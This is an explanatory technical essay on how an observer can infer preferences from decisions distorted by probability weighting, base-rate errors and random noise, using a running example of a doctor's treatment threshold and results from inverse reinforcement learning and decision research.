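Even if the weighting is a mistake, an observer needs a model of it to remove it. Wakker makes this point against the proposal to leave such patterns out of policy analysis. He thinks Oprea's results support prospect theory rather than replace it. He cites a method he published with Bleichrodt and Pinto in 2001, which treats probability weighting and loss aversion as irrational and removes their effects from observed choices to recover what people want.

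The same correction works for the doctor who counts only mistakes as losses. From her decisions the observer infers a cutoff between 0.087 and 0.129. Multiplying the logit of each bound by 0.69 gives a range for c of 0.165 to 0.211, or a cost ratio between 3.7 and 5.1, which contains the true value of 4. But the observer has to get the 0.69 from another source. Tversky and Kahneman could estimate it because they knew how many dollars were at stake in each gamble, whereas the observer is trying to find out how the doctor sees the stakes.

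Researchers in robotics and machine learning have built such models into inverse reinforcement learning. Majumdar, Singh, Mandlekar and Pavone did so in 2017 with coherent risk measures, which come from finance, and *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) continued this work. A coherent risk measure scores an option by its worst expected loss over a set of probability distributions, so a larger set represents a more cautious person. A common example is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

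Suppose the doctor judges each option by the worst half of cases. If she leaves patients with pain and a normal ECG untreated, the 12.9% who are having heart attacks make up 25.8% of the worst half, and the average loss there is 0.206. If she treats them, every case in the worst half is a needless treatment, with a loss of 0.2. So she treats them, and since her cutoff is 0.125, she again treats everyone with chest pain and nobody else. She does this without misjudging or distorting any probability. The two theories differ in other cases, because conditional value at risk never leads anyone to seek risk, while most people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment preferred a gamble to a large sure loss.

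Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use prospect theory more directly. They model a person who learns the value of each action by trial and error (Q-learning) and evaluates outcomes with a value function based on prospect theory. They prove that this learning process converges under conditions that their behavioural models satisfy. Their method then adjusts the parameters of the value function step by step until the model's behaviour matches the observed behaviour. The paper's examples show that the method can capture a wide range of attitudes to risk. But the method assumes that people decide in this way, so a good fit is not independent evidence that they do.

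*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon et al., 2020) tested whether a robot benefits from a risk-aware model of people, based on prospect theory, when it works with them. In one study, a person and a robot stacked cups together. The person could build a stable tower for a guaranteed reward or an unstable one that was worth more on average. One robot used the risk-aware model. The comparison robot used the noisy-rational model, in which people choose better options more often but not always.

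Online participants overwhelmingly chose the stable tower. The noisy-rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable one, so it got in their way and had to change its plan, which caused delays. The risk-aware robot correctly predicted the stable tower and helped. Kwon and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions were from what people did, using the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where lower is better. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the noisy-rational model −1.3, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

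The noisy-rational model fails here because it assumes that a person choosing between two options picks the one with the higher expected reward at least half the time, however low the rationality parameter β. No value of β can therefore fit people who mostly choose the other option. The risk-aware model includes the noisy-rational model as the special case without distortion, so it should fit at least as well on the data used to estimate it. The delays are better evidence than this fit that the difference matters in practice. However, the study tests prediction, and a robot can correctly predict that a person will choose the stable tower without learning whether they would still want it after thinking about the averages.

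Few researchers have followed this up since 2025. The closest successor is *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), which describes the use of prospect theory in learning rewards from human preferences as underexplored. Earlier risk-sensitive methods, it notes, often make the robot's own planning cautious without modelling caution in the people who judge its behaviour. (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method for training language models, borrows from prospect theory in another way.) People compare two robot behaviours, A and B, and the probability that they prefer A is

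P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (V(A) − V(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and V is the value of a behaviour. Standard methods use the expected reward for V. The 2026 paper replaces it with the value from prospect theory, with distorted probabilities and a steeper response to losses.

An invented example shows what the change can correct. A robot can carry a glass by a short route, with a 10% chance of dropping it, or take a slow, safe detour. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for losses and a linear value function, people weigh the 10% as if it were 17%. Under a standard method, their preference for the detour would imply that they consider a broken glass 1.7 times as bad as they really do. A robot trained on that estimate would be too careful with glasses even when the chance of a drop was 50%, a probability at which the same people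 would, if anything, take too little care.

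## Random noise in judgement and choice

People do not always choose the same way twice, so an observer who knew exactly which evidence a person ignores and how she distorts probabilities would still mispredict some of her decisions. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, review experiments in which people chose between gambles of similar expected value. Participants reversed their choice about 25% of the time when the same pair came up again. Some of these reversals reflected a gradual drift towards safer options, but more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent in an analysis that allowed for the drift.

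Inferring a person's preferences from their decisions therefore requires a model of noise. The observer's choice of model determines which decisions they treat as random errors and which as evidence of what the person values.

### Models of random choice

The simplest model assumes that people make slips at a constant rate. A doctor, for example, does the opposite of what she intends with a fixed probability, say 5%, however much is at stake. This model fits errors such as ticking the wrong box, but not choices between gambles, because people choose less consistently when the gambles' expected values are closer together.

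The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) that can capture this. Each option has a positive strength, and a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. Under this rule, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, which can lead to strange predictions. If the doctor is equally likely to give a drug or not, and the pharmacy starts to stock an identical drug under another name, the probability that she gives one of the two drugs rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under the rule.

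Random utility models describe how such probabilities could arise. Each time a person chooses, a random error shifts the value she sees in each option, and she picks the one that looks best. The model is called probit if the errors are normally distributed and logit if they follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve. Logit is the same as Luce's rule with strengths of exp(β × value). For two options, probit and logit give almost the same choice probabilities, so researchers can rarely tell from choices alone which is right.

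The noisy-rational model is this logit rule, and β is its rationality parameter. Treatment saves the doctor an expected loss of q − c, so

P(treat) = logistic(β(q − c))

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The next table compares this model with constant slips and with a model in which the noise affects her belief instead. In the last column, a random error shifts the log-odds she assigns to a heart attack, and its size is set so that the second row matches the noisy-rational model. All three doctors have c = 0.2.

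| Findings | q | Treated, with 5% slips | Treated, noisy-rational with β = 10 | Treated, with noise in judged log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, abnormal ECG | 0.667 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Pain, normal ECG | 0.129 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| No pain, abnormal ECG | 0.087 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The noisy-rational doctor has a loss of 65 per 1,000 patients, compared with 42.2 for the error-free doctor and 62 for the one who ignores ECGs. Most of the extra loss comes from the last row, where she treats 72 of the 571 patients who have neither finding. Real doctors presumably don't do this. The model predicts it because the loss from a mistake about these patients is only 0.193 on the c scale, less than three times the loss from a mistake about the patients with pain and a normal ECG. Noise in her belief would rarely lead her to treat the patients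 with neither finding, because on the log-odds scale they are almost seven times as far from her threshold as those with pain and a normal ECG.

Experiments with gambles show a similar weakness. Suppose one gamble offers a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and another offers a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The first is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. Its expected value is only £1 higher, so a model with noise in the values predicts as many reversals as for any other pair whose expected values differ by £1. Yet in two experiments that Sanborn and colleagues cite, people were inconsistent about such pairs only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time.

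Random-preference models can account for this by letting preferences vary. The doctor's c changes from one occasion to the next, but she applies the threshold rule correctly each time. Since c always lies between 0 and 1, she never treats a patient who is certainly healthy, whereas the noisy-rational doctor with β = 10 would treat 12% of such patients. For uncertain diagnoses, a suitable distribution of c can produce any rising curve of treatment rates, so we can't tell from the record whether her values or her calculations fluctuate.

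### What an observer can learn from a noisy doctor

In the noisy-rational model, the doctor treats a patient half the time when q = c. The observer can therefore estimate c as the value of q at which treatment is as likely as not, even if no patient has that probability. The log-odds of treatment, β(q − c), are linear in q. They are −0.71 for patients with pain and a normal ECG, and −1.13 for those with an abnormal ECG and no pain. The line through these two points has slope β = 10 and reaches zero at c = 0.2.

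An error-free doctor in the same ward would have shown only that c lies between 0.129 and 0.667. The noisy doctor reveals more because how often she makes a mistake depends on how much it matters to her. But the observer has to know the form of the noise and needs a long record to measure these frequencies, especially for two groups so close together in q. If the noise were actually in her judged log-odds, as in the last column of the table, the same calculation would give a c of 0.18 from these two groups and 0.24 from the two groups with chest pain. Both figures are fairly close to 0.2, but the difference between them would be a sign that the model was wrong.

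The observer cannot recover β separately from the scale of the doctor's values. In her original units, a needless treatment has a loss of 2 and a missed heart attack a loss of 8, so treatment reduces her expected loss by 10(q − c). A doctor with these losses and β = 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with losses of 0.2 and 0.8 and β = 10. In general, multiplying every reward by a constant and dividing β by the same constant changes no choice probability. A doctor may therefore decide consistently because she cares a great deal about her mistakes or because she calculates precisely.

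The parameter c does not have this problem because it is a ratio of costs. The problem arises again whenever the observer wants to know how much someone cares, for example to balance one doctor's preferences against another's. If the observer assumes the same β for both, the more consistent doctor will seem to have stronger preferences.

Researchers often deal with the confound by assuming that they know β. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) do so in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for an expert who acts over many steps. Their expert maximises total reward plus a bonus, inversely proportional to β, for keeping her actions unpredictable. For a single choice between two actions, this objective gives the logistic formula above. Doubling the rewards and halving β doubles the objective, so the best policy stays the same. Villin and colleagues also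 extend their guarantees to experts whose β differs from the assumed value, with an additional error.

### Where the noise arises

Sanborn and colleagues classify noise by the stage at which it enters a decision. Sensory noise affects what a person perceives, as when the doctor misreads a faint line on the tracing. Computational noise arises while she works out what the evidence means. Response noise comes afterwards, when she compares the options or carries out her choice.

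Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed an experiment to separate these sources. Participants saw a sequence of 2 to 16 cards with tilted patterns, at about three cards per second. The cards came from one of two or three decks, each favouring a different tilt, and participants had to name the deck. The best method is to work out how strongly each card supports each deck and add up the results.

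The length of the sequence helps to identify the source of the noise. A person chooses a response only once, so response noise should be the same after 16 cards as after two, whereas noise in perceiving or interpreting the cards should increase with each card. The variability of participants' choices grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, so response noise could not be the main source. Sensory noise could explain the growth only if participants could not distinguish tilts less than about 20 degrees apart. In a second experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues measured this threshold at 2.4 degrees.

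They conclude that errors of inference caused most of the shortfall from the best possible choices. About two thirds of the loss from these errors was random, and the rest came from systematic departures from Bayes' rule. The random errors alone wasted 30% of the information in each card. A later experiment by some of the same researchers supports the view that imperfect perception is not the main cause. In *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart calculated that optimal inference from equally imperfect perceptions would have been right 87.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for their participants.

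Random and systematic error need to be separated because a fixed mistake can look like noise. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that suboptimal inference is a major source of variability in behaviour, alongside noise in the brain. Suppose the doctor always overreacts to one feature of the tracing, but the observer has it recorded only as "abnormal". The observer sees her treat some patients and not others with the same q, and attributes the difference to chance. Repeating identical cases can expose this error, because a fixed rule gives the same wrong answer each time, while random noise makes the answers vary. Drugowitsch and colleagues used such repetitions, but hospital records rarely contain two identical patients.

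Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, studied 24 people in a task that did not require them to remember the base rates. A hundred dots on a screen marked equally likely positions for a target, so the density of the dots showed the prior distribution. Another dot gave a noisy clue to the target's position. Participants moved a cursor to where they thought the target was. The distribution changed from trial to trial and sometimes had two peaks.

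In the experiment by Acerbi and colleagues, participants achieved on average 87% of the best possible success rate, and did about as well when the displayed distribution had two peaks as when it had one. The researchers compared 24 models that combined different sources of error. The model that fitted most participants best included noise in reading the distribution, randomness in the decision, and rare lapses of attention. Noise in seeing the clue added little. The comparison shows which sources of error to include in a model, but not how much each contributed to the 13% shortfall.

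Participants chose at random, with the probability of choosing each position proportional to its posterior probability raised to a power k. With k = 1, a person chooses each answer as often as it is likely to be right, which psychologists call probability matching. With a very large k, a person always chooses the most likely answer. k was typically about 6. A doctor who considered both mistakes equally bad and followed this rule with k = 6.4 would treat a patient with a 67% chance of a heart attack 99% of the time, while a probability matcher would treat that patient 67% of the time. For such a doctor, the rule is the same as the log-odds model in the table. Acerbi and colleagues could not tell whether the randomness arose during inference or when participants selected an action.

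Most models treat the noise in each decision as independent. However, Sanborn and colleagues review research in which errors in successive judgements resemble each other over long stretches, and large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. They propose that the brain approximates probabilities by sampling hypotheses one after another, each usually close to the last. If they are right, twenty decisions from one shift contain less information about c than twenty decisions from different weeks, and an observer who assumes independence will be too confident in their estimate of c.

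### Awareness of one's own noise

People who know that their reading of the evidence is noisy should rely more on the base rate. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do. Participants saw a ring of eight striped patches and judged whether their average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers made the task harder either by lowering the contrast, which made each patch harder to see, or by making the tilts more varied, which made the average harder to work out. Each change reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

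On some trials, a cue told participants that one answer was 75% likely to be correct. They relied on the cue more when the contrast was low, as they should have. When the tilts varied, they relied on it less than in the easy condition, although they made as many mistakes as at low contrast. They were also overconfident on these trials. In another version, participants could decline to answer and receive a 75% chance of being marked correct. They declined less often when the tilts varied than when the contrast was low. A Bayesian model reproduces these results if it allows for noise in seeing the patches but not in averaging them.

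If doctors also fail to notice how unreliably they combine conflicting evidence, this could explain some base-rate neglect. For example, chest pain and a normal ECG are conflicting evidence and hard to combine. A doctor whose patient has both should fall back on the 10% base rate for such patients, but she may not realise how unreliable her own judgement of the evidence is.

The evidence on whether people allow for noise in their own calculations is mixed. *Late Bayesian inference in mental transformations* (Remington, Parks and Jazayeri, 2018) found that people's answers moved further towards their prior expectations when tasks required more complex mental transformations, which suggests that they can allow for this noise. People may find it easier to notice that an operation is difficult than that conflicting evidence makes their answer unreliable, but the two experiments differ in too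 many ways to tell.

### How noise becomes bias

When people do allow for noise, they replace some of the randomness with a systematic error. Suppose a person wants to judge a quantity x but has only a noisy internal signal of it. If values of x in her experience have a mean of μ and a variance of σ², the noise has a variance of ν², and both have normal distributions, then her best estimate lies between the signal and μ. Averaged over many occasions on which the true value is x,

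average estimate = w × x + (1 − w) × μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Greater noise means a smaller w and a stronger pull towards μ. This pull makes her estimates more accurate on average. If the noise has the same variance as the quantity itself, w is 1/2, and the adjusted estimate has half the mean squared error of the raw signal.

Now let x be the log likelihood ratio of the doctor's evidence, and suppose the evidence in her experience favours neither diagnosis on average, so that μ = 0. If w = 1/2, she gives the evidence an average weight b of 0.5, which is conservatism. If typical evidence instead has a positive strength, her estimates move towards that strength, which is how Augenblick and colleagues explained their card experiment.

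In the choices an observer sees, random error in comparing the options leaves the point at which the doctor is equally likely to choose either option at c, whereas the noise in the noisy-rational model moves that point because the doctor combines a noisy signal with a prior. With b = 0.5 and a 10% base rate, the point moves from 0.2 to 0.36, the same shift as for a conservative doctor without noise.

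Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive imprecision and small-stakes risk aversion*, explain caution about gambles in this way. In their model, people represent amounts of money imprecisely on a logarithmic scale, then estimate the amounts by combining these representations with a prior. Suppose someone can have C dollars for certain or X dollars with probability p. She cares only about expected value, but her estimate of log(X/C) is on average only w times the true figure. She is therefore equally likely to choose either option when

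X/C = (1/p)^(1/w)

With p = 1/2 and w = 0.8, she requires a prize of $2.38 for each certain dollar she gives up, although $2 would break even on average. An observer would call her risk-averse, though she has no dislike of risk. The required ratio is the same for small and large sums. Expected utility theory has difficulty explaining this, because a utility function curved enough to account for the rejection of small gambles implies absurd caution about large ones. The model also explains why her choices are inconsistent, since the imprecision that causes the apparent risk aversion also makes them random.

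In *Cognitive uncertainty* (2023), Enke and Graeber measure imprecision in judgement and choice by asking people how sure they are that their decision is the best one for them. In their experiments on gambles, beliefs and economic forecasts, people who were less sure responded less to differences in probability, and their answers lay closer to an intermediate value. Making the problems more complex had a similar effect. Enke and Graeber propose that this compression contributes to several patterns that researchers usually explain separately, including probability weighting, base-rate neglect and conservatism.

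If the doctor gave 80% weight to the correct probability and 20% weight to even odds, she would judge a 12.9% risk to be 20.3% and an 8.7% risk to be 17.0%. With c = 0.2, she would treat everyone with chest pain and nobody else, as would the doctor who ignores ECGs. Asking how sure she is of her decisions could help an observer tell the two doctors apart. Her answers would be an imperfect guide, because participants in the experiment by Herce Castañón and colleagues did not notice one of the main sources of their own errors.

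Tong and colleagues apply the same idea to probability weighting. They prove that when the noise in people's internal signals of probability is small, the average error has three parts. The limits of the scale push estimates inwards, because no estimate can fall below 0 or above 1. The prior pulls estimates towards the probabilities people expect to encounter. The third part pushes estimates away from the probabilities people represent most precisely, and arises only when precision varies across the scale.

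The usual weighting function has no error at 0 and 1, so the limits of the scale are unlikely to be the main cause, as they would produce the largest errors near these two points. Tong and colleagues conclude that people must represent probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1 and least precisely in the middle. A signal for a 5% chance could then more easily have come from a somewhat larger probability, which people represent less precisely, than from a smaller one, so the average estimate is too high.

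Tong and colleagues tested this on three existing datasets. In one, 86 people estimated the percentage of black or white dots in a display. In another, 75 people set prices for gambles, and in the third, 153 people made 187,150 choices between gambles. The researchers let the data determine both the prior and the precision at each probability. The estimated precision was highest near 0 and 1 in all three datasets. The model predicted behaviour better than standard weighting functions or a model with equal precision everywhere. It also did better on held-out data, which suggests that its advantage did not come just from using its flexibility to fit chance variation. The evidence from prices is less direct, because the researchers had to assume a value function to convert each price into a probability weight.

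In a fourth test, Tong and colleagues showed 26 people dot displays in which two percentages came up most often. Estimates moved towards these two values within one session, while precision remained highest near 0% and 100%. This contradicts an alternative theory in which precision follows the prior, since that theory predicts that estimates move away from the common values.

If the account is right, a person's weighting function depends partly on the probabilities she is used to. A doctor who mostly sees low-risk patients might overestimate a 13% risk less than a student choosing between gambles does, or might even underestimate it. The parameter of 0.69 from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment could be wrong for the doctor even if it described their students perfectly.

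### Two problems with fitting noisy choices

A standard logit model can reverse the effect of the preference that it is supposed to measure. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) prove this for risk and time preferences in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*. Suppose a person chooses between a certain $4 and an equal chance of $10 or $1. Her utility function is x^(1 − r) / (1 − r), or log x when r = 1, where r measures risk aversion. With β = 5, the logit model gives these probabilities of choosing the gamble:

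| Risk aversion r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(gamble) | 0.999 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Beyond a certain level of risk aversion (r), a more risk-averse person is more likely to take the gamble. Raising r makes the certain amount more attractive relative to the gamble, but for these amounts it eventually shrinks all differences in utility. The noise stays the same size, so the probability of choosing either option moves toward 50%. If someone chooses the gamble 35% of the time, an observer can't tell from that whether the person's r is about 0.8 or 5.

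A random-preference model avoids the reversal. If r varies from one choice to the next and the person always takes the better option for her current r, a shift towards higher values of r can only reduce how often she takes the gamble. The noisy-rational formula for the doctor also avoids it, because a higher c always lowers the probability of treatment. Methods that put curved utility functions into a logit formula, as some risk-aware models do, need to be checked for the reversal case by case.

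Noise can also create the appearance of a preference that nobody has. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) examine the common ratio effect in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. In a typical test, people choose between a certain $30 and an 80% chance of $40, then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second pair divides both probabilities of winning by four. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the $30 option in the first pair should also prefer it in the second. Many people switch to the $40 option, and researchers have taken this as evidence for probability weighting.

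Suppose a person follows expected utility theory apart from logit noise, and chooses the certain $30 in the first pair 83% of the time. The second pair divides the probabilities by four, which also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so she chooses the $30 option only 60% of the time. If the errors in the two choices are independent, she switches from $30 to $40 in 33% of cases and from $40 to $30 in only 10%. This imbalance looks like a systematic violation of the theory, although her preferences satisfy it.

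This simple noise cannot push one person's choices past 50%. A group's majority can still switch from the $30 option to the $40 one if some members strongly prefer the $40 option and the rest weakly prefer the $30 one, because the weak preferences approach 50/50 first as noise increases.

McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked people for valuations, such as how large the uncertain prize would have to be for the two options to be equally attractive. If people are as likely to answer too high as too low, their errors should not create a difference between the two pairs. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the valuations showed no systematic common ratio preference. When the same participants chose between options, noise could produce the common ratio effect.

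Careless valuations can imitate the fourfold pattern, as Oprea's critics pointed out, so valuations do not solve the problem in general. An observer who uses both valuations and choices can at least check whether the preference appears in both.

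## Why decisions alone cannot separate errors from preferences

Three doctors work in the ward of the running example. The first has c = 0.2 and never looks at ECGs. The second also has c = 0.2. She reads ECGs and judges every risk correctly, but gives small risks too much weight when she chooses. The third has c = 0.1 and makes no errors. By the earlier calculations, all three treat everyone with chest pain and nobody else.

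To help these doctors, a hospital would have to tell them apart. Of the patients with pain and a normal ECG, 13% are having a heart attack. The error-free doctor is right, by her own values, to treat these patients. The doctor who ignores ECGs should stop treating them, and so should the doctor who distorts probabilities, if the distortion is a mistake. A longer record from the same ward would not distinguish the doctors, because it would only contain more of the same decisions.

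### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem extends well beyond these three doctors. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and biases. An observer who knows her behaviour looks for a planner and a reward function that would together produce it.

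Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line. Choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour, and any reward function will do. For the doctors' record, this and two similar constructions give the following explanations:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | She treats patients with chest pain whatever she wants |
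| To treat patients with chest pain and no others, for its own sake | Perfectly |
| The exact opposite | She always picks the option she likes least |

Other ambiguities in preference inference are milder. Doubling every reward changes neither the person's decisions nor her ranking of the options. If several reward functions fit an error-free person in one environment, watching her in others can narrow them down. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. The explanations in the table all predict the same behaviour but attribute different preferences to her.

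This matters to anyone who tries to act on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the largest shortfall possible. The observer cannot rule out that reward function without assumptions about the planner.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A short program can turn any pair that fits into the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A short program can also turn the behaviour into any pair in the table, so those pairs are about as simple as a pair that fits can be.

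Another explanation also predicts the same decisions as the true one. It reverses the person's preferences and assumes that she plans for the opposite of whatever she wants. Since both reversals take very little code, this explanation is about as simple as the true one. Simplicity therefore cannot help an observer tell a doctor who wants her patients to live from one who wants them to die but consistently chooses the treatments that work against that goal.

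The argument depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the shortest program could stand for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions above are short, and admit that there is no settled definition of one. They also conjecture, without proof, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the pairs in the table, since it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Their conclusion holds even if this conjecture is false, because the true pair would then only tie with the absurd ones on complexity.

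They argue that several proposed repairs fail. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help, because the absurd pairs can run almost as fast as a program that simply produces the behaviour. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the explanation that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, and limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the explanation that she wants nothing. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but one could build new pairs by using one absurd explanation for half of the situations and a different one for the other half.

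Looking inside the person's head is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which explanation is right from the code Alice runs if they knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. That would be hard to work out for a human brain.

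The result shows that an observer must assume something about how people err, but it does not show that the assumption must be strong. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions that were not learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough to infer the rest from data.

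### Why "nearly optimal" is too weak an assumption

We could make the modest assumption that the doctor, despite her errors, does nearly as well as she could, so that her expected loss per patient exceeds the lowest possible by at most Δ. This assumption rules out the doctor who wants her patients dead, but Laidlaw and Russell prove in Lemma C.1 that it does not determine c.

In their counterexample, Δ = 0.01 and the diagnosis is certain for almost all patients. The other 8 in 1,000 have probabilities spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. A doctor treats everyone whose probability is above 0.3. She may have c = 0.3 and make no errors, or she may have c = 0.7 and treat far too readily. In the second case, her mistakes affect only the 4 patients in 1,000 with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. They add 0.8 to her loss per 1,000 patients, while the assumption allows 10. Her decisions are the same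 in both cases, so no method can distinguish them. In at least one case, any estimate will therefore miss c by 0.2 or more at least half the time, however long the record.

If the observer knew that the doctor made no errors, they could estimate c from this ward, though slowly. About 7,400 decisions would be enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% probability. The lemma holds because so few patients are near the threshold that even a badly misplaced threshold adds almost no loss. Laidlaw and Russell set the density of uncertain cases equal to Δ.

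With more uncertain patients, near-optimality does limit c. The following bound is original. Suppose the doctor treats from a probability of t upwards, when by her own values she should treat from c. A wrong decision about a patient with probability q adds |q − c| to her loss. If the density of patients is at least p everywhere between t and c, her mistakes add at least p(t − c)²/2 in total. Since this cannot exceed Δ,

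|t − c| ≤ √(2Δ/p)

With Δ = 0.01 and p = 1, the observed threshold is within 0.14 of c. A doctor who treats patients when their probability of a heart attack is at least 0.3 must then have a c between 0.16 and 0.44, so she regards a missed heart attack as between 1.3 and 5.3 times as bad as a needless treatment. In Laidlaw and Russell's counterexample, p = Δ and the bound is 1.41, which doesn't restrict c because c is always between 0 and 1.

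She does not even need to follow a threshold rule. For any two candidate values c < c′, either decision about a patient whose probability lies between them is a mistake under one of the candidates. Added up over these patients, the excess losses under the two candidates sum to at least p(c′ − c)²/4. If neither loss exceeds Δ, the candidates are at most 2√(2Δ/p) apart, so the midpoint of the range of such candidates is within √(2Δ/p) of the true value.

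The bound is weak in practice, since halving the uncertainty about c requires a doctor with a quarter of the excess loss. The bound also depends on Δ, the doctor's excess loss, which the observer cannot calculate from her record without knowing c.

### Errors of a known kind

An observer who knows what sort of mistake to look for can do better. Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.10 applies to a doctor who ignores an unknown set of findings as well as to one with unknown weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, the estimate of c is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of decisions reaches the order of

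(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c

Here p_c is again the density of cases near the threshold, measured by the probabilities that the doctor's own evidence supports. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the family of possible rules is. If the doctor uses only a few of many available findings, d grows in proportion to the number she uses and only logarithmically with the number available. An observer can therefore consider many possible findings without needing an enormous record of decisions.

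The 1/ε² arises because the observer now has to detect rarer disagreements. A band of width ε next to the threshold contains about p_c × ε of all patients. If the observer assumes the wrong set of findings and the resulting rule differs from the doctor's for a fraction ε of that band, the estimate of c can already be off by about ε. So the record must be long enough to reveal disagreements that affect only about p_c × ε² of patients.

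The remaining number, α, comes from the smoothness condition, which rules out cases where one kind of error leads to the same decisions as another at exactly one value of c. Laidlaw and Russell give an example of what can happen without it, in which the scores on two blood tests are always either both above zero or both below. Patients with a score of zero on the first test have a 40% chance of disease, and those with a score of zero on the second have a 60% chance. A doctor who looks only at the first test and has c = 0.4 treats exactly the same patients as one who looks only at the second and has c = 0.6. No record of their decisions can tell the two doctors apart, even though their decisions would differ if either doctor's c changed slightly. For doctors who ignore some findings, the condition holds if every other set of findings either gives all patients the same probabilities or leads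 to noticeably different decisions, and if the probabilities are not too concentrated at any one value.

Two further theorems show that every method needs some of the extra decisions. Theorem D.1 shows that in some problems, every method misses c by at least ε, with probability at least δ, when the number of decisions is below a constant times log(1/δ)/(p_c ε²). With p_c = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the constant in the proof gives about 5,800 decisions. If the observer knew the error, about 3,700 would be enough. Theorem D.2, which concerns the flexibility of the family, shows that with fewer than a constant times √d/(p_c ε) decisions, every method fails on some problem with probability at least 1/160. Laidlaw and Russell's summary of this theorem has ε² in place of ε, but the theorem and its proof support only the weaker bound, with ε. The guarantee grows with d and the lower bound only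 with √d, so the exact number of decisions needed remains open.

Theorem 4.10 does not solve the problem for the observer of the three doctors. Based on chest pain alone, each patient's probability is either 1/4 or 1/64, so the doctor who ignores ECGs sees nobody near her threshold of 0.2, and p_c is zero. The theorem does not apply to the doctor who distorts probabilities, because it assumes that she uses the best cutoff for her real c, and she uses 0.118 instead of 0.2. An error-free doctor with c = 0.118 would make the same decisions in every ward as long as the stakes stayed the same, so richer evidence and more decisions would make the observer more certain of the wrong value.

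### Data that separate the three doctors

Other kinds of data do distinguish the doctors. The table below shows how each one behaves under the models used so far. For the doctor who distorts probabilities, the reference point is the same as before, so only mistakes count as losses.

| Situation | Ignores the ECG, c = 0.2 | Distorts probabilities, c = 0.2 | No error, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ward, 10% base rate | Treats everyone with pain | Treats everyone with pain | Treats everyone with pain |
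| No pain, but a very strong ECG pattern | Does not treat | Treats | Treats |
| Ward with a 20% base rate | Treats everyone with pain | Treats everyone with at least one finding | Treats everyone with at least one finding |
| Same 20% ward, needless treatment twice as bad | Treats everyone with pain | Treats only patients with both findings | Treats everyone with pain |
| Stated probability for pain and a normal ECG | 25% | 13% | 13% |

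For the second row, suppose that a rare ECG pattern is 100 times as likely with a heart attack as without one. In a patient without pain, it raises the probability of a heart attack to 61%. If a doctor reads ECGs and still leaves such a patient untreated, her c must be above 0.61, which is impossible if she treats patients at 13%. One such decision could be a slip, but a few would show that she does not use the ECG. Ordinary abnormal ECGs in the original ward could not show this, because they raise the probability in patients without pain to only 8.7%, and all three doctors would rather not treat at that probability.

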